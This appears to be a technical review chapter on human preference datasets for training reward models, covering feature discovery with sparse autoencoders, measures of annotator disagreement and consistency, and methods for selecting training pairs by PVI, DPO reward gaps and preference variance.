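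In HH-RLHF, the chosen texts are only about three words longer than the rejected ones on average, yet adding length as an input raised the model's AUC from 0.74 to 0.77. A feature can be useful even when its average difference is small. The dataset mixes requests for help, where annotators may often prefer a longer answer, with attempts to provoke the assistant, where they may often prefer a short refusal. These tendencies would largely cancel in the average, but a model that can distinguish the two kinds of conversation could use both.

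### Finding features that nobody named

The checklist works only for features that an auditor thinks of. Movva and colleagues designed a three-step method to remove this limitation.

The first step is to find the ways in which the two answers in a pair tend to differ. OpenAI's embedding model text-embedding-3-small turns each answer into 1,536 numbers that represent its meaning. Subtracting answer B's numbers from answer A's describes the difference, but not in a form that a person can read. Movva and colleagues therefore train a separate sparse autoencoder on these differences for each dataset. This small network encodes each difference in a bottleneck of 32 values, then reconstructs the difference from them. On average, only four values may be non-zero for a given pair, so each value tends to represent one recurring contrast. Its sign shows which answer has more of the feature. Larger bottlenecks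 produced features that overlapped more and hardly improved predictions.

The second step describes the features in words. GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a slot has a large value and writes a short description of the contrast, such as "uses emojis". It writes five descriptions for each slot, each from a different set of pairs. To check a description, GPT-5 mini reads 300 other pairs and judges from the description alone which answer has more of the feature. Movva and colleagues keep the description whose judgments correlate best with the slot's values, and discard the feature if that correlation isn't statistically significant.

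Only the third step uses the labels. For each feature $j$, a logistic regression predicts whether answer A won:

$$\Pr(\text{A wins})=\sigma(\alpha+\beta_j z_j+\gamma\,\ell)$$

Here $z_j$ is the value of the feature and $\ell$ is the difference in word count. Because the equation includes length, $\beta_j$ measures what the feature predicts between answers of equal length. This serves a similar purpose to conditional usable information, but uses a linear formula instead of a neural network. Movva and colleagues convert the result into a change in win rate. A value of +19 points means that answer A's win rate is 19 percentage points higher when A has more of the feature than when B does.

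A regression on all 32 features reached an average AUC of 0.672, against 0.766 for the fine-tuned reward models. Movva and colleagues report this as 67% of the reward models' improvement over chance. In their preprint, the share varies widely by dataset. On LMArena, the features reached 0.700 against the reward model's 0.716, or 93% of the improvement. On HH-RLHF, they reached 0.587 against 0.789, or 30%.

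For the conversations that remained after filtering, a short list of readable contrasts predicts LMArena votes almost as well as a 3-billion-parameter model. In HH-RLHF, most of what the reward model learned is not on the list. Part of that signal is lost before the autoencoder is applied, since a regression on the full embeddings reached only 0.647. A feature that the embedding model doesn't represent can't appear in the results, however strongly it affects the labels. The absence of a worrying feature from the HH-RLHF list is therefore weak evidence that the dataset is free of it.

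Embedding the prompt together with the answer barely improved the regressions, raising their average AUC from 0.703 to 0.704. Movva and colleagues suggest that an answer often reveals the question, as when it begins by mentioning a trip to Rome for under $1,000. Alternatively, the labels may mostly reflect general tastes that have little to do with the request. Or the embeddings may not capture whether an answer fits its prompt, in which case a reward model that reads both texts would still benefit from the prompt. Removing the prompt from the fine-tuned Llama's input would help distinguish these explanations.

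Movva and colleagues also checked whether the features are meaningful. Some Community Alignment annotators had explained their choices in writing. A language model judged that 60% of 5,000 such explanations matched at least one of the four features active in the pair, compared with 33% for four randomly chosen inactive features. Three outside researchers rated 47 features and found all of them interpretable and 41 helpful. A rival method, Inverse Constitutional AI, uses a language model to propose principles that explain the choices. Of 50 features from each method, 43 from the autoencoders significantly predicted the labels, compared with 28 from Inverse Constitutional AI.

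### What a dataset can measure

Movva and colleagues distinguish measurable preferences from expressed ones. A preference is measurable if the two answers in a pair differ on a feature often enough for people's choices to show whether they favor it, and expressed if that feature predicts their choices. If both answers to every religious question were secular, the labels couldn't show whether people prefer secular answers, however many people the developer asked.

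PRISM and Community Alignment show how much this depends on where the answers come from. Both projects told participants to start conversations about values. PRISM drew its answers from 21 language models, and its pairs differ mainly in style, tone and whether the model engages with the question. Community Alignment instructed a single model to write four answers at once that reflect diverse values. Its pairs are more uniform in style and differ in content, such as whether the advice is optimistic or critical. The first two steps of the method don't need labels, so a developer can run this check before paying annotators.

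Usable information, estimated in bits, measures how well a model predicts choices between the answers that a dataset happens to contain. A developer could therefore get a high value from pairs that differ mostly in formatting and learn almost nothing about people's views on substance.

### Datasets that disagree

In nearly all the datasets, people favoured direct answers that stay on topic and structure over plain paragraphs. In LMArena, headings, lists and bold type raised the win rate by 19 points at equal length. Most other preferences are specific to one dataset, and several change direction between datasets.

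To compare the datasets on the same features, Movva and colleagues had GPT-5 mini judge a dozen general features in 10,000 random pairs from each. Flippant jokes raised an answer's win rate on Reddit and LMArena but lowered it in HH-RLHF. An informal tone raised the win rate in LMArena but lowered it more than any other feature in PRISM. Reddit users liked a critical stance that stresses harms, but Community Alignment annotators did not.

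Preferences in these datasets conflict most sharply over refusals. In LMArena, refusing the user's request lowered the win rate by 31 points, the largest effect of any feature in that dataset. Movva and colleagues read the pairs with the highest values for this feature and found that the refusing model had usually been right to refuse a toxic request and that the winning answer was often unsafe. Avoiding sexual content also lowered the win rate by 14 points. This effect remained after they removed every pair with an explicit refusal, so annoyance at being refused does not fully explain it. In HH-RLHF, by contrast, complying with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing lowered the win rate by 14 points.

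Developers often train on several datasets at once, and opposite preferences can then cancel. By a rough calculation, a shift of 31 points means that a refusal beats a non-refusal about 34.5% of the time in LMArena, and a shift of 14 points means that it wins about 57% of the time in HH-RLHF. On such pairs, knowing which answer refuses provides 0.07 bits of information about which answer is preferred in LMArena and 0.014 bits in HH-RLHF. If a developer mixes equal numbers of these pairs and the text doesn't reveal their source, refusals win about 46% of the time, and knowing which answer refuses provides only 0.005 bits. An auditor who measured only the mixture might conclude that people hardly care about refusals, although the annotators of both datasets do. If the text does reveal the source, for instance through the style of older models, a reward model could learn both preferences and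 apply either one to a new prompt.

For a company that wants a safe assistant, LMArena users' votes against refusals are label bias, and Movva and colleagues show that reversing a small number of these labels makes the resulting reward model safer. An adult who writes fiction and is tired of refusals might disagree that the votes are biased, at least for sexual content.

### Correlates, not causes

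Movva and colleagues state that their features correlate with annotators' choices but may not cause them. The regression controls only for length, and refusals differ from other answers in many other ways.

In Community Alignment, answers that emphasise environmental sustainability have a win rate 34 points lower, probably because the annotators objected to answers that were off the point. One user asked for stylish outfits for a formal event, and the losing answer recommended renting or buying second-hand for the sake of the planet. Another wanted to build a first website and was told about hosting companies that use renewable energy. A dislike of environmentalism seems a less likely explanation, since three quarters of the annotators place themselves in the political centre or on the left.

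A reward model trained on these pairs may not learn that distinction, because it can lower its loss by penalising any mention of sustainability. It might then give a low score to a good answer about cutting a household's carbon emissions, where sustainability is clearly relevant. HH-RLHF carries a similar risk, since its annotators disliked answers that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question, by 14 points. They may have wanted a straight answer where one was possible, but a reward model could learn to penalise uncertainty even where nobody knows the answer. To find out what the Community Alignment annotators objected to, someone could take answers to questions where sustainability matters, write a second version of each that doesn't mention it, and ask new annotators to choose between the two.

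## What studies of annotators show about disagreement

Most public datasets record one vote per pair, and reward models extract only about 0.1 to 0.3 bits from each vote. The models may be missing information in the text, or people may disagree so much that there is little to predict. Distinguishing between these explanations requires several votes on the same pair.

### The ceiling that disagreement sets

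Suppose a share $q$ of some population would choose answer A over answer B, and each vote comes from a person drawn at random. Write $m = 2q-1$ for A's lead, which runs from −1 to 1. Two people drawn at random make the same choice with probability

$$q^2+(1-q)^2 = \frac{1+m^2}{2}$$

A predictor that sees only the text does best by always choosing the majority's preference, which is right with probability $(1+|m|)/2$. It can extract at most $1-H(q)$ bits of information. Averaging each quantity over all pairs gives the dataset's ceilings on accuracy and information. These ceilings depend on how disagreement is spread, as two imaginary datasets show.

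| | Every pair splits 75–25 | Half the pairs are unanimous, half split 50–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Two raters agree | 62.5% | 75% |
| Best possible accuracy | 75% | 75% |
| Most bits per pair | 0.189 | 0.5 |

In the 75–25 dataset, an annotator who guesses another's vote from their own opinion is right 62.5% of the time, while a model that names the majority's choice is right 75% of the time. More generally, because $|m|$ is never smaller than $m^2$, the best predictor always does at least as well as one person predicting another. A single vote reflects that person's tastes and mistakes, which a reward model trained on many votes can average out. A reward model that beats human agreement is therefore good at predicting votes, but it may not be a better judge of answers than people.

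Agreement alone bounds the accuracy ceiling but doesn't determine it. If two raters agree with average probability $a$, the best achievable accuracy lies between $a$ and $(1+\sqrt{2a-1})/2$. The available information is lowest when every pair has the same split and highest, at $2a-1$ bits, when the dataset mixes unanimous pairs with even splits.

| Agreement between two raters | Best possible accuracy | Most bits per pair |
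|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60–72% | 0.15–0.20 |
| 70% | 70–82% | 0.31–0.40 |
| 80% | 80–89% | 0.49–0.60 |

A 3-billion-parameter model extracted about 0.11 bits of signal per pair from LMArena, according to the earlier conversion. That is more than half of the signal available in the text if two visitors to the site would agree on 60% of those pairs, but less than a quarter if they would agree on 80%.

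These limits apply to predicting a single person's vote. If a developer asks three people about each pair in the 75–25 dataset and records the majority, the label matches the response most people prefer 84% of the time. The ceiling rises to 0.375 bits, about double that for a single vote, even though people's preferences are the same. The limits also assume that the predictor doesn't know who is voting. If half the population always prefers brief answers and the other half long ones, a model that knows which group a voter belongs to could predict every vote.

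### Agreement in datasets with several votes per pair

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024; not the Zhang of *Data Checklist*) obtained the individual annotators' votes for two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. MultiPref contains about 10,000 pairs of answers. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts compared each pair on a five-point scale that allowed ties. HelpSteer2, from the chip maker Nvidia, contains about 12,000 pairs, and three to five annotators scored each answer separately for helpfulness from 1 to 5. Nvidia's first release of HelpSteer2 had left out the pairs with high disagreement.

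Zhang and colleagues measured agreement with the quadratic-weighted Cohen's kappa, which compares the squared distance between two people's ratings of the same pair with the squared distance expected if their ratings were unrelated. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. They call a pair "diverging" if annotators disagreed about the winner and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverge. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, at least one annotator strongly preferred one answer and at least one other strongly preferred the opposite answer.

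Nvidia's later datasets have much higher kappas. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), the HelpSteer2 annotators compared the two answers directly, on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to +3 (the second is much better). The scale had no zero, so annotators couldn't declare a tie, though they could reject both answers as invalid. The raw kappa was 0.489. It rose to 0.843 after the researchers kept only the three most similar ratings for each pair and dropped the 10% of pairs where even those were more than two steps apart. Dropping a further 22%, where the average rounded to zero, raised it to 0.878. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) followed a similar procedure with over 6,400 annotators and 40,476 pairs, and reports a kappa of 0.890.

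The high values come largely from the filter. If three annotators chose among the six ratings by rolling a die, only 28% of pairs would pass the two-step filter, but those pairs would have a kappa of about 0.83, or 0.86 after dropping averages that round to zero. (This counts −1 and +1 as two steps apart, as the filter does. Counting them as one step apart gives 0.76 and 0.77.) The real annotators clearly agreed more than chance, because 90% of their pairs passed. But even the pass rate somewhat overstates their agreement, since a pair with five ratings can't fail. At least three of the five must favour the same answer, and ratings on one side of the scale are never more than two steps apart. The raw value of 0.489 is therefore the best guide to how much these annotators agreed.

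*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) and other studies with repeat votes, discussed below, test whether people agree with themselves. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, reanalysed MultiPref to see whether it matters which people a developer hires. The two experts on a pair disagreed with each other 50.1% of the time, counting a tie as a third possible verdict. On 2,885 pairs, the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowdworkers. The experts and crowdworkers chose opposite winners on 9.2% of these pairs.

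Chance could produce this apparent difference between two kinds of annotator. If all four people came from a single population that splits 75–25 on every pair, then when both groups of two were unanimous, they would choose opposite winners 18% of the time. Shuffling the four annotators between the two groups and checking whether reversals become rarer would test for a real difference. Jha offers some separate evidence for one. Three language models that judged the same pairs agreed with the crowdworkers' majority more often than with the experts', by 4 to 7 percentage points.

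Averages hide most of the disagreement between annotators. Jha ranked the six chatbots in MultiPref by expert votes and by crowd votes, and got the same ranking both times. A reward model learns from individual pairs of responses, so matching chatbot rankings are weak evidence that its training labels are reliable.

### What people disagree about

To find out why annotators disagree, Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and drew up a list of causes. Three of them then classified 50 new pairs from each dataset and agreed moderately (kappa just under 0.6). Disagreement over a pair can have several causes, so the columns below add up to more than 100%.

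| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Underspecified request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Refusing for safety reasons | 16% | 0% |
| Factual and other errors | 14% | 24% |

One user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server". One answer described the database in the first person, and the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input. Both are reasonable readings of the request. In another pair, a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and one model answered in 356 words while the other used 53.

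Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual taste rather than mistakes. Their examples show convincingly that reasonable people could disagree about these pairs, but their percentages are weaker evidence about what caused the disagreement. Answers often differ in length even when everyone prefers the same one, and the researchers didn't classify comparison pairs on which annotators agreed. They also didn't ask annotators for their reasons or have them vote again. Someone who picked the 53-word answer may like brevity, or may have been too tired to read the other.

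The same study tested whether a reward model can detect contested pairs. Ideally, a Bradley–Terry model would give the two answers in such a pair similar scores, so the researchers trained models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and used a small score gap as a sign of disagreement. On MultiPref, the AUC for finding strongly contested pairs was slightly worse than chance, at 0.458 when they trained on majority labels and 0.438 when they trained on every individual vote.

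They then trained a model to predict both an answer's average score and how much people's scores vary. Its AUC for predicting disagreement on MultiPref was 0.615, and it predicted votes almost exactly as accurately as the Bradley–Terry model (66.4% and 66.3%). Disagreement about a pair is therefore somewhat predictable from the text. Datasets that record only one winner per pair lose this signal, and estimates of usable information about the winner don't include it.

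### Three worlds behind an even split

If 100 people split evenly between two answers, they may have made random errors, hold firm and opposite opinions, or see no difference and choose only because the form requires it. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that forced choices cannot distinguish these cases if the data don't link votes by the same person.

In their model, a person asked about a pair prefers A (+1), prefers B (−1) or has no preference (0). Someone with no preference who must choose tosses a fair coin. Each person has an average response to the pair over many imagined occasions, from −1 for someone who always picks B to +1 for someone who always picks A. Three quantities then describe the population:

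- $\mu$ is the average of these personal averages, or the overall lean towards A.
- $\tau$ is their variance from person to person, or lasting disagreement.
- $\alpha$ is the probability that a response is "no preference".

The share of forced votes for A is $(1+\mu)/2$. It doesn't depend on $\tau$ or $\alpha$, which can take any values that satisfy

$$\alpha \le 1-|\mu|, \qquad \tau \le 1-\alpha-\mu^2$$

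For an even split, $\mu$ is zero, and three extreme worlds fit the same votes.

| | Everyone wavers ($\tau=0$, $\alpha=0$) | Two firm camps ($\tau=1$, $\alpha=0$) | Hidden ties ($\tau=0$, $\alpha=1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes for A | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Two different people disagree | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| One person votes differently the second time | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| People who abstain if they can | 0% | 0% | 100% |

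More voters don't help here, just as they don't help with random flips. Asking the same people twice identifies the two camps, and letting them abstain identifies the hidden ties. A developer needs both repeated questions and an option to abstain to measure all three quantities.

The formula for repeat votes is short. Code a vote for A as +1 and a vote for B as −1, so that the product of two votes is +1 if they agree and −1 if they don't. For two different people, the average product is $\mu^2$. For two votes by the same person, it is $\mu^2+\tau$, because a firm opinion shows up both times. The probability of disagreement is half of one minus the average product, so

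$$\Pr(\text{two people disagree}) - \Pr(\text{one person disagrees with themselves}) = \frac{\tau}{2}$$

If two people disagree on 40% of votes and each reverses 30% of their own, $\tau$ is 0.2. If each reversed 40%, $\tau$ would be zero and all the disagreement would come from wavering or hidden ties.

Saravanan and colleagues suggest a different action for developers in each of the three worlds: averaging out the noise if $\tau$ and $\alpha$ are both low, personalising the model if $\tau$ is high, and asking for more information or abstaining if $\alpha$ is high. Their experiments use only synthetic data generated from the model itself. Each simulated pair had 512 anonymous votes, plus up to 64 repeat votes and 64 votes with an option to abstain. A rule using only the anonymous votes chose among the three actions at close to chance level, and only a rule using both kinds of extra vote reliably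 chose all three correctly. This confirms that the method works if people behave as the model assumes, but it doesn't test whether they do.

The main doubtful assumption is that a person's two votes are independent apart from the influence of their lasting opinion. Someone who remembers their earlier choice may repeat it for consistency, which would make wavering look like a firm opinion. A longer gap between the votes reduces this risk but gives people time to change their minds.

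Measuring $\tau$ for each pair is also impractical. To classify with 95% confidence a single pair whose $\tau$ and $\alpha$ lie 0.1 from the thresholds, the paper's guarantee requires about 15,000 repeat votes and 61,000 anonymous ones. The guarantee is conservative, but no developer will collect anything like that many votes for one pair. Estimating the average $\tau$ over a dataset takes far fewer votes, because the formula also holds for averages. With 1,000 pairs, each labelled twice by one person and once by another, the standard error of the average is roughly 0.045.

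### Asking the same person twice

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports repeat votes from 10 of its 87 participants. All 87 compared pairs of answers to their own past ChatGPT questions, where one answer drew on stored personal information and the other did not. After three days, the ten judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). The rate was 73.9% when they had first called an answer "much" better and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly" better, but with so few repeats, this gap could easily be due to chance. A switch to "about the same" also counts as a change, so outright reversals may be less common than these figures suggest.

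Each participant saw answers based on their own life, so raters cannot be compared with each other and $\tau$ cannot be estimated. Repeated votes can still be used to estimate a ceiling on accuracy. If the 68% agreement between sittings replaces agreement between raters in the earlier formula, even a perfect predictor of each person's preferences could match only 68% to 80% of votes. This assumes that every change was a reversal and that the two sittings were independent. For "much better" votes, the range is 74% to 85%. The study's own reward model, tested only on such clear preferences, reached 72.8%, so it may have little room to improve. However, the ceiling is based on only 46 repeats and could be off by more than ten points.

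### Checking whether annotators try

Some disagreement comes from people who click at random to finish sooner. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, ask how an employer could detect them. In their model, an annotator judges a pair carefully with probability $\eta$ and otherwise tosses a coin. The obvious check is to compare the annotator's votes with an expert's. If a careful annotator would choose A with probability $p$ and the expert would do so with probability $p_e$, they agree with probability

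$$\frac12 + 2\eta\left(p-\frac12\right)\left(p_e-\frac12\right)$$

When both probabilities are 0.75, an annotator who makes a full effort agrees with the expert 62.5% of the time, as before. One who guesses on a fifth of the pairs agrees 60% of the time. By a standard sample-size calculation, an employer would need to have about 4,100 pairs checked to tell the two annotators apart with a 5% risk of error in each direction. If the employer can pay experts to check that many pairs, it may make as much sense to have them label the data instead.

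Liu and colleagues propose inserting duplicate pairs into the annotator's own work instead. If a careful annotator repeats their vote 90% of the time, one who guesses on a fifth of the pairs does so 82% of the time, and it takes about 200 duplicates to tell the two apart. This method's advantage depends on careful annotators being consistent. If they repeat their votes only 68% of the time, as in the three-day study, telling them apart takes about 1,900 duplicates.

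Duplicate items can't be used to tell whether a consistent annotator is applying the right standard. Someone who always picks the longer answer without reading either would get a perfect consistency score.

### Removing disagreement or keeping it

Developers who treat disagreement as error usually take a majority vote or drop contested pairs. Wang and colleagues dropped about 30% of HelpSteer2-Preference, arguing that nobody can confidently say which answer is better in those pairs. A reward model trained on the rest topped the public RewardBench leaderboard in October 2024. Wang and colleagues also cite earlier results in which models trained on HH-RLHF scored no more than 60% on RewardBench's hardest chat questions, while a similar model trained on HelpSteer2 scored above 80%. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) offers a possible explanation, reporting that in initial experiments, mixing pairs with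 opposite preferences led reward models to rely on superficial cues such as text formatting.

None of this isolates the effect of disagreement, because HH-RLHF and HelpSteer2 also differ in their prompts, the quality of their answers and how carefully their developers trained the annotators. RewardBench gives every pair one correct winner, so a reward model gets no credit for recognising that people would disagree. Filtering also makes the labels look more learnable, as with the Reddit pairs. In the imaginary dataset with equal numbers of unanimous pairs and even splits, dropping the splits raises the ceiling from 0.5 bits to 1 bit, even though the reward model learns nothing new about the remaining pairs.

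Researchers who want to keep disagreement in the data often train on soft labels. If three of four annotators chose A, the label is 0.75 instead of 1. The cross-entropy loss is linear in the label, so this is equivalent to training on each vote separately if every pair has the same number of votes. Soft labels stop the reward model from treating a 3–1 split as unanimous. When Zhang and colleagues trained on individual MultiPref votes, the model's average probability for its preferred answer fell from 79% to 67% on pairs where nobody had rejected the majority's choice. The AUCs above show that training on individual votes didn't help the model recognise contested pairs.

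One reason is that a Bradley–Terry model can express disagreement only by shrinking the score gap. Two dull answers that nobody cares about and two answers that divide people sharply both get a gap near zero. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, give each answer a mean score $r$ and a standard deviation $s$, so that the probability of preferring A is

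$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{r_A-r_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2+s_B^2}}\right)$$

Doubling every $r$ and every $s$ leaves this probability unchanged, so preference pairs alone can't determine how large the disagreement is. Fang and colleagues fix the scale by also recording whether each answer exceeds a low and a high quality threshold. They report better results than other reward models on MultiPref, HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 and a fourth dataset. The thresholds come from other reward models or language models acting as judges, so some of the gain may come from this extra supervision. The votes are still anonymous, so $s$ doesn't separate lasting differences between people from wavering by individuals.

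Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, argue that the right way to treat disagreement depends on the task. If annotators count how often a name appears in a document, any disagreement is a mistake. If they decide whether a remark is sexist, they have to draw on their own experience and beliefs, and their disagreement is worth recording. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of the subject, makes a related distinction between systematic and random variation.

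High agreement can even be a bad sign. Kraus and Kroll recount how researchers wrote very strict rules for rating television violence. Their raters agreed well, but the rules put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. The rules made the ratings more predictable by moving them away from what viewers mean by violence.

Preference datasets mix tasks that have a correct answer with tasks that depend on taste, so a single rule for handling disagreement is hard to defend. If annotators split over two solutions to an equation, someone has probably made a mistake, and checking the solutions is better than counting votes. If they split over how long an answer about necklaces should be, a majority vote records a difference in taste as a difference in quality. Dropping the pair avoids this, but the reward model then scores such answers using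 what it learned from other pairs. Keeping the individual votes, with an anonymous identifier for each annotator, takes almost no extra effort and lets a later developer decide again how to handle the disagreement.

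## Experiments that select training pairs by score

A score such as pointwise usable information (PVI) might identify pairs in a preference dataset that have wrong or useless labels, and removing those pairs might improve a model trained on the rest. Researchers have tried this with several scores. Models trained on the best subsets often perform as well as models trained on the full dataset, and sometimes better, but the results conflict on whether to drop the pairs that are hard for a model or train almost entirely on them.

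### Direct preference optimisation

Most of these experiments use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits the policy directly to the pairs. The policy $\pi$ starts as a copy of a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. DPO gives each answer an implicit reward:

$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The constant $\beta$ sets the scale. An answer has a high implicit reward if training has made the policy much more likely to generate it. DPO minimises the usual Bradley–Terry loss with $\hat r$ in place of $r$.

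The policy therefore also serves as a reward model, and its held-out accuracy is the share of unseen pairs in which the preferred answer has the higher implicit reward. Zhang and colleagues, who designed the data checklist, call this reward accuracy. They also report preference accuracy, the share of pairs in which the policy is more likely to write the preferred answer than the rejected one. Preference accuracy is harder to interpret because a long answer tends to have a low probability whatever its quality.

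### Dropping pairs with negative PVI

Zhang and colleagues scored training pairs with T5-base, dropped those with negative PVI and trained the open model Mistral-7B on the rest. They tested it on unfiltered held-out pairs from the same dataset.

| Training pairs | Number | Reward accuracy | Preference accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF harmlessness, all | 43,000 | 72.74% | 60.42% |
| HH-RLHF harmlessness, without negative PVI | 35,000 | 73.53% | 64.63% |
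| HH-RLHF harmlessness, random subset | 35,000 | 71.40% | 60.72% |
| UltraFeedback, all | 61,000 | 72.35% | 55.05% |
| UltraFeedback, without negative PVI | 34,000 | 71.00% | 55.50% |

On the harmlessness data, the filter raised preference accuracy by 4.2 points. A random subset of the same size hardly changed that accuracy, so the gain came from the choice of pairs. Reward accuracy rose by only 0.8 points. On a test set of 2,000 pairs, each accuracy would have a standard error of about one point, so the smaller gain could be due to chance.

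The filter helped little on UltraFeedback, where preference accuracy rose by half a point and reward accuracy fell by 1.35 points. It removed 44% of the pairs, which suggests that T5-base had predicted only about 56% of GPT-4's choices. Dropping every pair that such a weak predictor gets wrong is close to dropping pairs at random. Even so, the policy lost little accuracy, and training on fewer pairs saves computing time.

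Zhang and colleagues also divided UltraFeedback into five groups of 12,000 pairs by PVI and trained a policy on each. The lowest group gave the worst reward accuracy, and the middle and upper-middle groups gave the best. Pairs with very high PVI were less useful, presumably because the policy learns little from a contrast that is already obvious.

To find out what a low PVI means, they read the eight harmlessness pairs with the lowest values and judged three mislabelled and three ambiguous. In one pair, a user asks for tips on stealing from the cash register at work. The reply labelled as better offers a "comprehensive guide", while the other asks whether the user is trying to get caught and fired. The PVI is −1.92, so T5-base gave this label a probability of about 13%. A worker who forgot that the task was to pick the *more* harmful reply could have produced such a label. Eight extreme cases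 are weak evidence about the other 8,000 or so pairs that the filter removed, all of which had a PVI closer to zero.

### Dropping pairs of very unequal length

A developer can also filter pairs by a specific feature, such as length. Length accounts for more than half of the signal that T5-base can use in SHP, so Zhang and colleagues dropped every SHP pair in which one comment was more than twice as long as the other, leaving 110,000 of 199,000 pairs. The policy's average answer shrank from 108.8 words to 56.6, while preference accuracy fell by only 0.11 points and reward accuracy stayed about the same.

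Accuracy hardly changed, which is surprising because the test set still included pairs with very unequal lengths. The two comments in a remaining training pair could differ in length by up to a factor of two, so the policy may still have learned that longer comments tend to win. The experiment did not compare the quality of the short and long answers or include a random subset of 110,000 pairs for comparison. Still, two policies with nearly the same held-out accuracy wrote answers of very different lengths, so a large change in behaviour can leave held-out accuracy almost unchanged.

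### Keeping only the hard pairs

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, recommend nearly the opposite of a PVI filter. They take a language model that has already been through DPO and calculate the implicit reward gap of each pair:

$$\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)$$

They then keep the 10% of pairs with the smallest gaps and train a new model on them.

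They argue from the gradient, which determines how far a pair shifts the model's parameters in one training step. For the Bradley–Terry loss, the gradient is proportional to the probability the model gives the losing answer. If the gap is 3, this probability is 5% and the pair changes the model little, because the model already predicts the label. If the gap is zero, the probability is 50%.

The probability keeps rising when the gap is negative, and reaches 95% at a gap of −3. There the model scores the losing answer well above the winning one, and the label may well be wrong. Qi and colleagues call negative gaps undesirable and restrict their argument to gaps of zero or more. But they rank pairs from the lowest gap upwards, so the most negative gaps come first. Unless the selecting model agrees with more than 90% of the labels, the selected 10% consists entirely of pairs with negative gaps.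 Such high agreement is unlikely on SHP, where even Stanford's own preference models fall well short of it. A PVI filter based on the same model would discard all of these pairs.

Still, reward models trained on the pairs were useful. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, and measured its accuracy on RewardBench, a public test. Skywork and RLHFlow in the table are public collections of mostly machine-labelled pairs.

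| Dataset | 10% with the smallest gaps | Random 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 70.6% | 68.8% | 70.1% |
| Skywork | 75.9% | 71.9% | 78.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.3% | 70.2% | 73.9% |
| RLHFlow | 75.2% | 73.9% | 75.6% |
| HH-RLHF | 70.5% | 68.0% | 71.1% |

The selected pairs beat a random tenth of the data on every dataset but beat the full dataset only on SHP. Qi and colleagues say that the selected pairs surpass the full dataset in more than 67.5% of cases. This figure seems to count RewardBench's categories separately, but even then the selected pairs win only 11 of 20 comparisons in the main results. The largest loss relative to the full dataset is for reasoning questions on Skywork, where accuracy fell from 83.5% to 61.4%.

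If most of the selected labels had been wrong, the reward models would probably have scored below 50%, so the selecting model must have been mistaken about many of these pairs. The most extreme pairs look less reliable. Training on the 5% of SHP pairs with the smallest gaps gave an accuracy of only 62.8%. A shortage of data probably doesn't explain this, because that 5% contains about 19,000 pairs, while 7,700 pairs from Skywork were enough to reach 75.9%. It would help to know how many of the selected gaps were negative and how many of those labels a careful reader would reverse.

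Qi and colleagues also used the selected pairs for DPO. They tested the policies on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model compares a policy's answers with those of a fixed baseline. After a correction for length, the policy trained on the selected tenth of Skywork won 20.6% of comparisons, against 18.1% for the policy trained on the full dataset. A policy trained on a random tenth won 19.6%, so more than half of the 2.5-point gain came from training on less data.

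### Scores that need no labels

PVI and the reward gap can reduce training time, but someone must pay for the labels first. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, instead choose which prompts are worth labelling. A language model writes $n$ answers to each prompt (five in the experiments), and an existing reward model predicts the probability $\hat p_{ij}$ that answer $i$ beats answer $j$. The preference variance is the average squared distance of these probabilities from one half:

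$$\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\left(\hat p_{ij}-\tfrac12\right)^2$$

The score is close to zero for "Are you an AI assistant?" because all the answers are alike. It is much higher for "How to hack a computer?" because some answers may give instructions while others refuse.

Guo and colleagues support this choice with a theorem that a prompt's DPO gradient is at most a constant times the cube root of its preference variance, computed from the policy's own implicit rewards. If so, the policy could learn very little from a prompt with low variance. But the theorem can't hold for arbitrary labels. When DPO starts, the policy equals the reference model, so every implicit reward is zero, every predicted probability is 50% and the variance is zero. The bound would then make the first gradient zero, and training could never begin. A second theorem uses the external reward model's variance and avoids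 this problem by adding an error term for the disagreement between the implicit and external rewards. That term is large at the start of training, so the case for preference variance depends mainly on the experiments.

In the main experiments, the reward model that chose the prompts also labelled the answers, with the highest-scoring answer as the winner and the lowest-scoring as the loser, so every label agreed with that model's scores. Guo and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on half of the Chatbot Arena prompts at a time. The length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval was 36.2% for the half with the highest variance, 33.6% for a random half and 32.9% for the half with the lowest variance. On UltraFeedback prompts, the figures were 36.2%, 34.9% and 34.8%, in the same order. These results suggest that clear contrasts between answers help when labels are consistent, but they can't tell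 us what happens when labels are wrong.

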